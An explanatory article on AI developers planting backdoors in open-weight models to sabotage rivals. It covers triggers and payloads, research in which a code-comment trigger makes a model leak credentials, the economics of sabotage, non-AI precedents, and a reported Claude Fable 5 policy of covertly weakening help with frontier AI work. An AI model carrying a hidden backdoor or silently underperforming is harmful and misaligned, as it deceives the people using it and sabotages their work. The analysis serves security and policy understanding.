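# Backdoors planted by a model's own developer to sabotage competitors that build on it

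## What the scenario is and how companies build on one another's models

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trains or writes into the model and that appears only under a chosen condition. The company that made the model could plant one to sabotage a competitor, although discussions of backdoors usually assume that the culprit is a hacker. The company would release the model for others to build on, and the backdoor would damage the competitor's product while everyone else's copy worked normally.

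Companies build on one another's models, sometimes on a direct competitor's, which gives developers an opportunity to sabotage rivals through the models they release. As of late 2026, no such sabotage has been publicly confirmed. The evidence that it could work comes from experiments in which researchers plant backdoors and measure their effects. The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that it has not happened, because a successful backdoor would look like an ordinary weakness in the victim's product.

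### Developer A, rival B and hospital C

Suppose developer A trains a model that writes software. A sells a coding assistant built on the model and also publishes the model for anyone to download. Company B downloads it, trains it further and sells a competing assistant. Hospital C uses the model unmodified to write scripts that move laboratory results between its record systems.

Before release, A trained the model to write subtly worse code whenever the input contains signs of B's product. The code still runs, but it has a few more bugs than it should, or it lacks a security check that the model would have included for anyone else. B's customers gradually conclude that A's assistant is better.

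A publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. One model discussed below has about a trillion weights, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading through them. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, usually without the training data. B therefore receives the result of A's training but can't see what went into it.

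B starts from A's released model, called the *base model*. B then trains it further on new data, which changes its weights. This is called *fine-tuning*, and B's finished model is a *derivative* of A's. Developers can also make derivatives by merging two models, compressing one, or training a new model on the outputs of an old one (*distillation*).

A backdoor's *trigger* is the condition that sets it off, and its *payload* is what the model then does. In the running case, the payload is the worse code. The trigger might be the name of B's assistant, which B's software plausibly includes in the standing instructions it sends to the model with each request. Most attackers have to get their trigger in front of the model, for instance by slipping it into a file the model will read, but A would not have to because B's own software would supply it.

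Researchers measure a backdoor by its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. Write *x* for an ordinary input, *x*<sub>δ</sub> for the same input with the trigger added, *M* for the model and *a*\* for the payload. Then

attack success rate = Pr[ *M*(*x*<sub>δ</sub>) = *a*\* ]

false triggering rate = Pr[ *M*(*x*) = *a*\* ]

where the second line gives the share of clean inputs on which the payload appears anyway. These definitions follow Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, who studied an arrangement close to the one between A and B: an attacker supplies a base model, and an unsuspecting developer trains it further into a coding agent. Their trigger was a particular comment in the source code, and their payload was a command that sent the user's stored credentials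 to an outside server. They tested the model on 100 partly finished coding sessions that contained the trigger and 100 matching sessions that did not. Immediately after planting, the attack success rate was 100%. When they checked the clean sessions during the reinforcement learning that came later, the command appeared in none of them.

The second result concerns C, the hospital. With a false triggering rate near zero, the model works well for C, and C says so to anyone who asks. B therefore can't learn from C's satisfaction what B's own customers are getting.

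The formulas suit a payload that is clearly present or absent, like a stolen password. "Subtly worse code" is harder to score because every model writes some bad code, so it makes sense to compare how often the model does so with and without B's name in the input. If it leaves a security hole in 12% of tasks with the name and 8% without it, A's backdoor accounts for the difference of four percentage points, though neither rate looks alarming on its own.

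The related term *secret loyalty* means a model's undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. It can be much broader than a backdoor, since a model secretly loyal to A might favour A in many situations that nobody listed in advance. A backdoor that sabotages B is a narrow version, with one target and one trigger.

### Who could have planted it

If B's assistant did turn out to contain a backdoor, A would not be the only suspect.

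An outsider could have planted the backdoor by altering A's published file and uploading the altered copy under a plausible name. This takes few resources. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran that model inside a command-line coding tool, it leaked the project's credentials once the trigger appeared. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Both were demonstrations, but they matter because so many copies of models pass through third parties. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing models, reported that independent or unaffiliated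 developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and that many of them compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models.

B can defend itself fairly well against an outsider who alters its copy of the model along the way. In joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file they received matches the one the developer published.

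An insider is harder to catch. An employee of A could add poisoned examples to the training data, or alter the weights shortly before release, without the company's knowledge. A would then sign the file in good faith, and the signature would be valid. But once someone reports a suspected backdoor, A has good reason to investigate, and it can search its training data, logs and earlier saved versions of the model.

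Nearly all of this stops working when the saboteur is A itself. A chose the data, ran the training, and wrote the documentation from which B learns how the model was made. Only A could have a copy of the model from before the backdoor was added, and it may not have saved one. Nobody outside the company has anything to compare the release against, and a valid signature confirms only that B received the sabotaged file intact.

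Help Net Security quoted F5 Labs researchers as saying that developers of Chinese open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data, and that nobody guarantees the integrity of the training pipeline. The same is true of most open-weight models from other countries. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend relying on provenance because, as they write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." That advice doesn't protect B from a backdoor planted by A, because B already knows the file came from A. The model's behaviour is most of what B has left to examine.

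### A file or a service

So far, A has given B a file. Many developers instead keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, so customers send in requests and get answers back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. He said the company controls your dealings with some helpers, while you can take others home and use them as you like.

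The two arrangements give a saboteur very different options. If B used A's model through A's service, A could alter the model at any time. It could identify B's requests by their account, so it wouldn't need a trigger in the weights. It could also stop the sabotage the next day, and B would have no copy of the altered model to examine. Or A could openly cut off B's access. OpenAI planned to end access to its models for Cursor, a maker of coding tools, on November 12, 2026, but announced that day that it was extending access for the time being, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

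If A releases the model's weights, it gets only one attempt at planting a backdoor. Before release, it has to choose which rival to target, guess how that rival's product will identify itself, and hope the behaviour survives any training B adds. After release, A cannot fix a mistake or withdraw the file, and B can keep the file, along with the evidence it contains, for as long as it likes. The advantage for A is that the backdoor needs no further attention and keeps working even if B never contacts A again.

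Many real arrangements fall between these two, because a third company often runs the open weights for a fee. As long as that company runs the published file, A has no more power to alter it than if B ran it on its own machines.

### Products that start from another company's model

The clearest real counterpart to B is Cursor. In early 2026 it competed with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which left it little room on price, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explained. In March 2026 Cursor released its own model, Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

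The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) sets out how the company got from one to the other. The team chose the base on running performance and on internal tests of how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own code, how much it knew about programming and how well it kept track of a program's state. These criteria are all about capability and speed. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor then trained it in stages:

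- Continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large, mostly code dataset. The team did most of this on passages of about 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) and then extended the length to 256,000.
- A short phase of supervised fine-tuning on selected coding tasks.
- Large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks in a copy of Cursor's working environment and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

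Cursor modified Kimi heavily. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. The scores are mixed evidence for the natural inference that little of Kimi remains.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
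|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The gain is very large on Cursor's own kind of work. But on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software problems in several programming languages, Composer 2 scores less than a point above the figure Moonshot reports for the base model, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls the two similar. So much of Composer 2's ability on that test was probably already in the base model when Cursor downloaded it. A share of computing power also does not measure how much behaviour a derivative inherits. A backdoor could take very little training to insert, and it might or might not survive a lot of later training.

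Nothing on record suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. Moonshot welcomed the result, saying that Cursor had used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership", in a statement that Dataconomy (2026) reproduced. Composer 2.5, which Cursor shipped in May 2026, also started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, according to handyai (2026) in *Model Drop*. If that checkpoint had contained a backdoor, it could have reached a second product without Moonshot doing anything more.

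Another example is Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It launched its SWE-2 model in September 2026, and LLM Reference's *SWE-2* (2026) lists the base as Kimi K3, Moonshot's next large model. Moonshot also sells Kimi by subscription (Krywko, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026), so it plausibly competes with Cursor and Cognition for some of the same programmers.

Other adopters look more like C. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the legal technology company Harvey trained its Harvey Tenet model on top of Kimi K3, having previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen into a system called Snowdon, then built Thomson-1 on Snowdon for document review that it used to run on Anthropic's Claude. Both companies switched from services that the developer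 could change to weights that the developer could not change. Neither appears to be much of a commercial threat to the developer whose model it built on.

The best current figure for how many companies build on others' models comes from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. Nolan reports that in July 2026, 6.1% of Ramp's business customers that buy AI paid for a platform that rents out access to open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. By comparison, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, so buying a closed service is still the normal choice. *The best Chinese open-weight models* (Understanding AI, 2025) reports that several organisations rule out Chinese models altogether for branding or compliance reasons.

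The 6.1% figure is rough and probably too low. It includes businesses that rent an open model and never adapt it, but it leaves out companies that download weights and run them on their own machines. Many evidently do something like this, since Constellation Research cites a count of more than 151,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face alone. The figure also leaves out everyone who buys a finished product built on someone else's model. For example, companies that paid for Cursor in March 2026 were using Kimi, but Cursor's announcement did not mention it. Cursor confirmed the base model after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, and its co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that leaving it out "was a miss".

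## When harming the companies that build on its model would pay a developer

Moonshot welcomed Cursor's Composer 2, although the two companies plausibly compete for some of the same programmers. A developer in that position benefits when other companies adopt its model but loses sales when their products beat its own. Economists have studied this conflict in telephone companies, which sold rivals access to their lines while competing with them for callers. Their work helps explain when harming a customer is profitable, but it applies only partly to AI, because the telephone companies' rivals could not buy access elsewhere.

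### Raising a rival's costs

A company can hurt a competitor through predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until the competitor gives up. The company loses money on every sale and can only hope to earn it back later.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a company can do better by raising a competitor's costs than by cutting its own prices to drive the competitor out. A rival with higher costs quickly produces less, so the company can raise its price or sell more straight away. It doesn't need more money than the rival, and it gains even if the rival stays in business. In their model of one dominant company facing many small ones, the strategy is profitable if, at the dominant company's current output, it raises the price that company can charge by more than it raises the company's own average cost.

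A backdoor would add little to A's cost of serving each customer, so A would easily meet the cost condition of that test. The price condition is harder to meet, because hurting B may barely raise the price A can charge if customers can choose among several good coding assistants.

Other economists doubted that the theory described much real conduct. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Coate and Kleit accepted its logic but called its practical uses "extremely limited". They checked it against two well-known cases and found that the facts did not fit it.

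### Suppliers that compete with their customers

The theory applies most directly to a company that sells its rivals something they need. Before the breakup of AT&T in 1984, for example, MCI had to buy local connections from AT&T to compete with it in long-distance calls. *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist* (Economides, 1998) models a company in AT&T's position. The company is the only supplier of an input, charges everyone the same price for it, and also sells the finished product. It can raise its rivals' costs through delays or poor quality, but it collects no revenue from doing so. The companies compete by choosing how much to produce, and the market price adjusts (*Cournot competition*).

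Call the supplier A. Let *r* be the extra cost per unit that A imposes on its rivals, and Π be A's profit. Then

dΠ/d*r* = (*w* − *c*) d*Q*/d*r* + *q*<sub>A</sub> *P*′ d*Q*/d*r* + (*P* − *s* − *w*) d*q*<sub>A</sub>/d*r*

where *w* is the price of the input, *c* what it costs A to make, *s* the other costs of each finished unit, *Q* total sales, *q*<sub>A</sub> A's own sales, *P* the market price, and *P*′ the change in that price when total sales rise by one unit. The three parts are:

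- the profit A loses on the input, because total sales fall;
- the extra money A makes on its existing sales, because the market price rises;
- the profit on the additional units A sells.

Economides proved that the sum is always positive under these assumptions. If an extra sale by a rival added to A's total profit, the market price would have to be below the rival's own costs, and the rival would sell nothing. A therefore gains by raising *r* until its rivals leave the market.

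An example with invented numbers shows where the money comes from. Suppose A and B are the only sellers, the market price is 100 minus total sales, A charges B a fee of 20 per unit, and neither company has other costs.

| Extra cost imposed on B | Market price | A's sales | B's sales | A's fees from B | A's income from its own sales | A's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
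| 15 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 200 | 2,025 | 2,225 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

With an extra cost of 15, B loses ten sales and A gains only five. At the old price of 40, those five sales would bring in 200, the same amount A loses in fees. All of A's gain of 225 comes from charging 5 more on each of its 45 sales.

Economides also showed that the result holds if A lowers the quality of what it supplies, so that customers will pay less for B's product. That is closer to what a backdoor does. But A gains nothing if it raises costs equally for every company, including its own business.

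Later papers with different assumptions reached different results. *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage* (Beard, Kaserman and Mayo, 2001) assumes that the companies sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices (*Bertrand competition*). It finds that the supplier has an incentive to sabotage only when regulation holds down the price of the input. The likely explanation is that a supplier free to set its price can charge its rival more and keep the money, whereas sabotage only destroys value. A developer that gives its weights away resembles the regulated supplier because it earns nothing directly from B. However, the developer chose to charge nothing and could charge for its next model.

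Whether sabotage pays also depends on the kind of harm. In *Incentives for Sabotage in Vertically Related Industries* (2007), Mandy and Sappington found that raising a rival's costs typically pays whether companies compete on quantity or price. Reducing demand for the rival's product often pays when they compete on quantity, but not when they compete on price. A plausible reason is that B would cut its price to keep its customers, and A would have to respond.

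This finding counts against the running case, because worse code mainly makes B's assistant less attractive and AI companies set prices. It isn't decisive, though, because AI companies also have to secure computing capacity in advance, so they compete somewhat more as if they were choosing quantities, and because worse code could also raise B's costs if the assistant needs more attempts to finish each task.

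Mandy (2000), in *Killing the Goose That May Have Laid the Golden Egg*, concluded that theory alone can't determine whether sabotage pays. Using data on the US telephone industry, he found that suppliers were likely to discriminate against rivals unless policy gave them a reason to refrain. An equivalent estimate for AI would require data on where B's lost customers go and what A earns from them, and companies rarely publish either.

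Theory doesn't settle which rival A would sabotage, either. Mandy, Mayo and Sappington (2016), in *Targeting efforts to raise rivals' costs*, found that a supplier typically prefers to sabotage an industry leader when companies compete on quantity, but a weaker company when they compete on price. A's largest competitor therefore isn't necessarily the most likely victim.

### A simple condition

These models mostly ask whether sabotage would raise profits if nobody punished it. Sappington and Weisman (2005), in *Self-Sabotage*, noted that the literature often leaves out the cost of carrying it out. For a hidden backdoor, the main cost is the risk of exposure. A rough condition that includes it is

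expected gain = *q* × (*d* × *m* − *w*) − *p* × *F*

where

- *q* is the number of sales the rival loses;
- *d* is the share of those sales that go to the saboteur;
- *m* is the saboteur's profit on each sale it gains;
- *w* is the fee it used to earn on each of the rival's sales;
- *p* is the chance of exposure;
- *F* is what exposure would cost the saboteur.

Suppose, with invented figures, that B loses 10,000 sales, A picks up a fifth of them and makes $100 on each, and B had been paying A a fee (*w*) of $10 per sale. Before counting the risk of exposure, A gains 10,000 × (0.2 × 100 − 10) = $100,000. If the weights are free, *w* is zero and A gains $200,000. If exposure would cost A $10 million, the sabotage stops being profitable once the chance of exposure is above 1% with the fee, or above 2% with free weights.

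The fee can remove A's incentive to sabotage B. In this example, A gains nothing from sabotage if it earns $20 or more on each of B's sales. *Pricing to preclude sabotage in regulated industries* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2017) similarly recommends prices that give a regulated supplier a high profit on the input and a low profit on the finished product, so that it has no reason to raise its rival's costs.

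The share *d* depends on what else B's customers can buy. If ten similar assistants are on sale, most customers who leave B will go to someone other than A. If A sells no competing product, *d* is zero. Similarly, Sappington (2006) argues in *On the Merits of Vertical Divestiture* that a supplier with no stake in the retail business has nothing to gain from sabotage.

The formula assumes that A's price stays the same, so it understates the gain in a market like the one in the table. In other ways it overstates the gain. It treats *q* as something A can choose, but B can drop A's model. Cursor, for example, compared several base models on internal tests before it chose Kimi. If B runs such tests inside its own product, B's name will probably be in the input, and the backdoor will lower the model's score. If A wants B to keep using its model, it can then take away only the model's lead over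 the next best one, unless the damage is of a kind that B doesn't measure, such as a missing security check.

The cumulative chance of exposure also grows over time, since A cannot withdraw the file. If it grows by about 0.5% a year, it passes 2% during the fifth year.

A loss of $10 million is also unrealistically low for a large developer. If A stood to lose $1 billion, a gain of $200,000 would justify sabotage only if the chance of exposure were no more than 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A large developer would therefore need to take far more business from B to profit from sabotage, but as B's losses grew, B would have more reason to investigate.

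### What free weights change

Releasing weights for free removes the fee that normally gives a supplier a reason to want its customers to do well. Sappington notes that sabotage may increase as a supplier's profit on the input falls. But a developer can still earn money from a free model. Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi as part of a commercial partnership, so Moonshot may have earned something from that use. A popular free model can also bring its developer paying customers for other services.

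B also loses the protections of an ordinary supply contract. A paying customer can negotiate quality standards and refuse to renew if the supplier falls short. Regulators gave telephone companies' rivals further protection with *parity requirements*, which oblige a supplier to serve competitors on the same terms as its own retail business. A trigger would let A discriminate against B even in an open-weight release, which appears to satisfy parity because everyone downloads the same file.

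The third change works against A, because people who never deal with A can study the file. This is why A would want the backdoor to spare C, the hospital. C doesn't compete with A, so harming it wins A no customers, but every bystander that encounters the payload might trace it. If each affected bystander independently had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, about 200 of them would bring the total chance of exposure to 2%, which would wipe out the gain in the example with free weights. A backdoor with a loose trigger, or one that spreads to other companies' models, could easily affect that many.

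### Motives that the formula leaves out

A government might want B's product to fail whether or not A profits. Sappington and Sidak (2003) found in *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* that a public enterprise can have stronger incentives to act against competitors than a private company, even though it cares less about profit. In the formula, an owner that wants market share may value each captured sale at more than the profit on it.

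A state could also want a backdoor for the access it would give to other people's computers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a hypothetical attack in which Chinese intelligence officers poison an American company's coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs when it recognises an American software environment. In their scenario the officers break into the company from outside, but a government could instead put pressure on a developer in its own country. The government might tolerate a risk that no ordinary company would accept.

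Banerjee and Aarne are more doubtful that states would put much effort into an attack just to make a model perform worse. They judged such attacks unlikely at current AI capabilities, because they saw no urgent race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence and AI was not yet instrumental to developing weapons. They think this could change soon.

A might also want to slow B's AI research. If B's engineers use A's model to write their training software, subtle faults could waste weeks of their work. A would gain time, which *q* doesn't include. That time could be worth far more than a few thousand subscriptions if both companies believe that whoever builds the next major system first will take most of the market. But B's researchers might be more likely than ordinary customers to notice the faults, because running careful comparisons is part of their job.

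A might also want to deter copying, by making its model spoil any unauthorised product that a rival derives from it. Deterrence only works if rivals know about the threat, so A would have good reason to announce what it had done. That would look more like copy protection than the hidden backdoor in the running case, where sabotage works best if B never learns of it.

### Why most developers would probably refrain

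A has easier ways to hold B back than planting a backdoor. It can keep its best model for its own product and publish a weaker one, release the weights several months late, or charge competitors for a licence. It can do all of this openly, so there is no secret for anyone to expose.

Sappington and Weisman studied a related strategy, in which a supplier makes its input more expensive for everyone, including itself. In their simplest case, with one rival, this is profitable only if the rival's costs rise by more than (2 − θ²)/θ times the rise in the supplier's own costs, where θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two products are. The multiple is 3.5 when θ is 0.5 and about 1.3 when θ is 0.9. An AI developer can avoid raising its own costs by publishing a weaker model that it doesn't use itself.

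If exposed, A would also lose much more than B's business. Companies that had not been harmed would wonder whether they were next, and many would switch to another base model. A would lose the wide adoption that probably led it to release the weights, and it could face legal penalties. Banerjee and Aarne agree that companies have reputational reasons to prevent such failures, although they doubt that market incentives alone will fund adequate defences. Not planting a backdoor costs much less than defending against other people's, so concern for reputation should do more to deter developers from sabotage than to make them fund defences.

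The secret would be hard to keep inside A, too. Several employees might know about the backdoor, and any of them could later leave, fall out with the company or join B. Their knowledge adds to *p* even if no outsider could find the backdoor by examining the weights.

These restraints are weakest for a developer with little to lose. A company close to bankruptcy can't lose much more than it is still worth, and a developer that expects its government to protect it may not fear lawsuits or lost foreign customers. For either, *F* could be small enough that a modest gain would make sabotage worth the risk.

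## Recorded cases of suppliers degrading rivals' products or work

Having a lot to lose from exposure should deter most large developers from sabotaging competitors, but it did not stop Microsoft, Intel and HP from each shipping a product that treated competitors' goods worse under a condition it had not told users about. A Polish train maker faces a similar accusation, which it denies. None of these cases involved AI. The closest AI case is a restriction that Anthropic placed on its own model in June 2026. Anthropic planned to hide the restriction from the users it affected, but agreed within two days to make it visible.

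### Four cases from outside AI

In the early 1990s Windows ran on top of DOS, a more basic operating system. Microsoft sold one version, MS-DOS, and Digital Research sold a competing one, DR DOS. In late 1991 Microsoft sent testers a trial version of Windows 3.1 containing code that checked for internal details specific to MS-DOS. If the check failed, Windows displayed an error number and a message to contact Microsoft, though the tester could press a key to continue. The code, which Microsoft had partly encrypted, became known as AARD after a signature inside it.

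Programmers Geoff Chappell and Andrew Schulman decoded the AARD code, and Schulman published an analysis in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in 1993. Microsoft said it had tested Windows only on MS-DOS and wanted to warn testers who used anything else. The finished version of Windows 3.1 still contained the code, but Microsoft had disabled it. Caldera, which later bought DR DOS, sued Microsoft and obtained its internal emails. In one, Microsoft executive Brad Silverberg wrote that the user was supposed to feel uncomfortable and suspect DR DOS when bugs appeared. The companies settled in January 2000, before trial, and court records released years later put the payment at $280 million. Caldera's complaint covered much more than the error message, so the share of the payment for AARD is unknown.

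Intel's case is closer to the one between A and B, because the hidden condition ended up inside other companies' products. Intel makes processors and also sells a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a processor can run. Software built with the compiler could contain several versions of the same routine and choose between them on each machine. In a 2009 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Intel had designed the compiler to base this choice on who made the processor. On a chip from AMD or another rival, the software ran a slower version even if the chip could handle the fast one. Software companies unknowingly passed this on to their customers, and the rival's chip appeared to be at fault.

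In a 2005 lawsuit, AMD accused Intel of designing its compiler to make programs run slower on AMD chips. Independent programmers examined compiled programs and found a check for the chip's manufacturer. Intel denied breaking the law. In 2009 it paid AMD $1.25 billion to end a much wider dispute. In 2010 it settled with the FTC without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to tell developers that its compiler might not optimise as well for other companies' chips, and set up a $10 million fund to reimburse those who wanted to rebuild their software.

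On September 13, 2016, many HP OfficeJet printers stopped accepting other companies' ink cartridges that had worked until then. HP had distributed the instruction months earlier in a firmware update, but it was set to take effect on that date, so nothing seemed wrong when the update arrived. Because the affected printers all began rejecting cartridges at once, customers and cartridge sellers soon traced the cause. HP said it was blocking cartridges with copied security chips. It apologised for not explaining this properly and offered an update that removed the block. It later paid $1.5 million to settle a class action in the United States, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2020 the Italian competition authority fined it €10 million, partly for not telling buyers clearly about the restriction.

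In 2022, several trains that the Polish company Newag had built for regional railways would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS hired three members of the security group Dragon Sector, who presented their findings in a 2023 talk, *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains*. They found code in the control software that disabled a train if it had stood for days at coordinates matching the workshops of Newag's competitors. In some trains, pressing an undocumented sequence of buttons in the cab removed the lock. Newag denied writing any such code, suggested that someone else had tampered with the software, and sued both SPS and the researchers. Polish prosecutors opened an investigation. The disputes were still unresolved at the end of 2024.

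In all four cases, skilled investigators could find the condition, such as a check for an Intel chip or a list of coordinates, by reverse-engineering the software. A language model's weights contain no such line of code, so an investigator who suspects a backdoor has much less evidence to work with.

The penalties also affect whether sabotage is profitable. HP's are the clearest example because the main complaint was about the hidden condition. Its American settlement and Italian fine totaled less than $15 million, which a company of that size can easily afford. An AI developer might lose more, since customers who can't inspect a model have to rely on the developer's description of what it does.

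### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the smartest model available to the public. The company also published a 319-page *system card* describing how it had tested the model and what safeguards it had added. According to page 13, Fable would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced language models, and users would not be able to tell.

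Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, and the software developer Willison (2026) both quoted the original. Anthropic's three examples of the work it had in mind were building the software for a model's first, largest round of training, building the systems that spread training across many computers, and designing specialised AI chips.

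Fable also had restrictions on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, and on attempts to copy the model through its outputs. In those areas a *classifier*, a separate AI system that screens requests, passed anything suspicious to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. For frontier development there would be no notice and no switch to another model. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable's effectiveness through methods such as these:

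- **Prompt modification:** Anthropic's system changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- **Steering vectors:** the system adds a chosen set of numbers to the model's internal calculations while it answers, which pushes the answer in a particular direction without changing the weights.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning:** Anthropic trains a small set of weights, often separate from the main model, which it can then switch on for selected requests.

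Anthropic did not specify which of these it was using. Its revised *System Card* (2026) describes the original limits only as "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities. It also reports that early prototypes of the limits made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of "apparent distress". The version Anthropic launched did not increase those signs compared with the unrestricted model. A saboteur would face a similar problem, because a model that visibly struggles whenever B uses it would soon attract attention.

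Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be heavy. If exactly 0.1% of organisations were affected, accounted for all the affected traffic, and used Fable as much as the average customer, 30% of their traffic (0.03 ÷ 0.1) would get weaker answers. Companies that train AI models probably use Fable far more than average, so the true share could be much lower. Nobody can work out how much of one competitor's traffic is affected from an average over all customers.

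### Why Anthropic limited the model and hid it

Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up AI development, particularly by helping other companies build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards, and that it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would avoid helping those "most willing to violate these terms".

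Safety and competition are hard to separate here. Most companies capable of frontier development compete with Anthropic, so slowing them down serves both aims. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic calls the limits "competitive use safeguards".

Neither aim required secrecy. Anthropic later explained why it hid the limit, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on June 11. Users who see a notice when a classifier catches a request can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, so Anthropic has to spend time making a visible classifier robust before release. A hidden limit gives users nothing to test against, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few false alarms.

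This argument should apply at least as strongly to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Anthropic did show a notice. Anthropic probably treated them differently because it had already used classifiers for dangerous requests on earlier models, whereas frontier development was a new category. Hiding the limit also meant that users couldn't report when the classifier had caught a harmless request, so nobody outside the company could test whether 0.03% was right.

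### The reaction and the reversal

In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported criticism from open-source researchers who often oppose Anthropic and from safety experts who usually side with it. Lambert, who builds open models, objected most to the deception. He wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had elsewhere, and concluded that the policy had far more to do with keeping its competitive position than with safety. Researchers might have paid for Fable, at twice the price of Opus, and received deliberately weakened help.

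Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would greatly strengthen the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Will Brown, of the open-source company Prime Intellect, felt Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

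Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would keep moving and Anthropic would gain power over the rest. In a thread that Willison excerpted, Howard, who does not want to slow AI down himself, argued that a leading company that did should stop its own staff from using the model for this work and let others have it. His argument is a strong reply to Anthropic's worry about the overall pace of development, but a weaker one to its worry that others would build equally risky systems with poorer safeguards. But the limits depended on the type of work, so they would have weakened the answers given to careful and careless competitors alike.

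Some commentators objected only to the secrecy, arguing that Anthropic was entitled to stop customers from using its best model to build competing ones as long as the customers could see it happening. Lambert partly agreed once the policy had changed. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he wrote that he had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, and that the silent manipulation damaged his trust in the company more than a restriction would have. He still wanted academics and non-profit researchers to have access without the safeguards. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

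The secrecy also affected customers whose requests Anthropic never touched. Even if fewer than one organisation in 1,000 received weakened answers, none could be sure whether it was one of them, so any strange answer about machine learning became suspicious. Customers already had some reason to be wary because, Goldman notes, Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its coding tool, earlier in 2026 in ways that developers said made it worse.

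Anthropic backed down late on June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and by June 11 it had rewritten the system card. Anthropic's own apps would send requests flagged by the new classifier to the latest Opus model and show users which model had taken over. Developers who connected their own software to Fable would get a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have another model answer automatically.

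Anthropic made the restriction visible but kept it in place. A company spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false alarms as a result while Anthropic refined its classifiers. Fable's existing filters were already producing false alarms. On June 10, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable "What is protein?" and was moved to a weaker model.

It isn't clear how much worse the hidden limits made Fable's answers, because nobody appears to have published a test comparing its answers with and without them. Anthropic disclosed the limits on page 13 of the system card, and both Goldman and Understanding AI trace the outcry to that passage. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead reports that researchers noticed the model refusing or weakening certain tasks, and it incorrectly states that Anthropic hadn't disclosed this in its documentation.

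### How close this came to a backdoor

The Fable limits and the backdoor in the running case would both make a model less useful to a competitor without telling it. They differ in several ways:

| | Fable 5's original limits | A's backdoor against B |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A passage in the system card | None |
| Location | Anthropic's own service | The weights B downloads |
| Trigger | The subject of the request | A sign of B's product |
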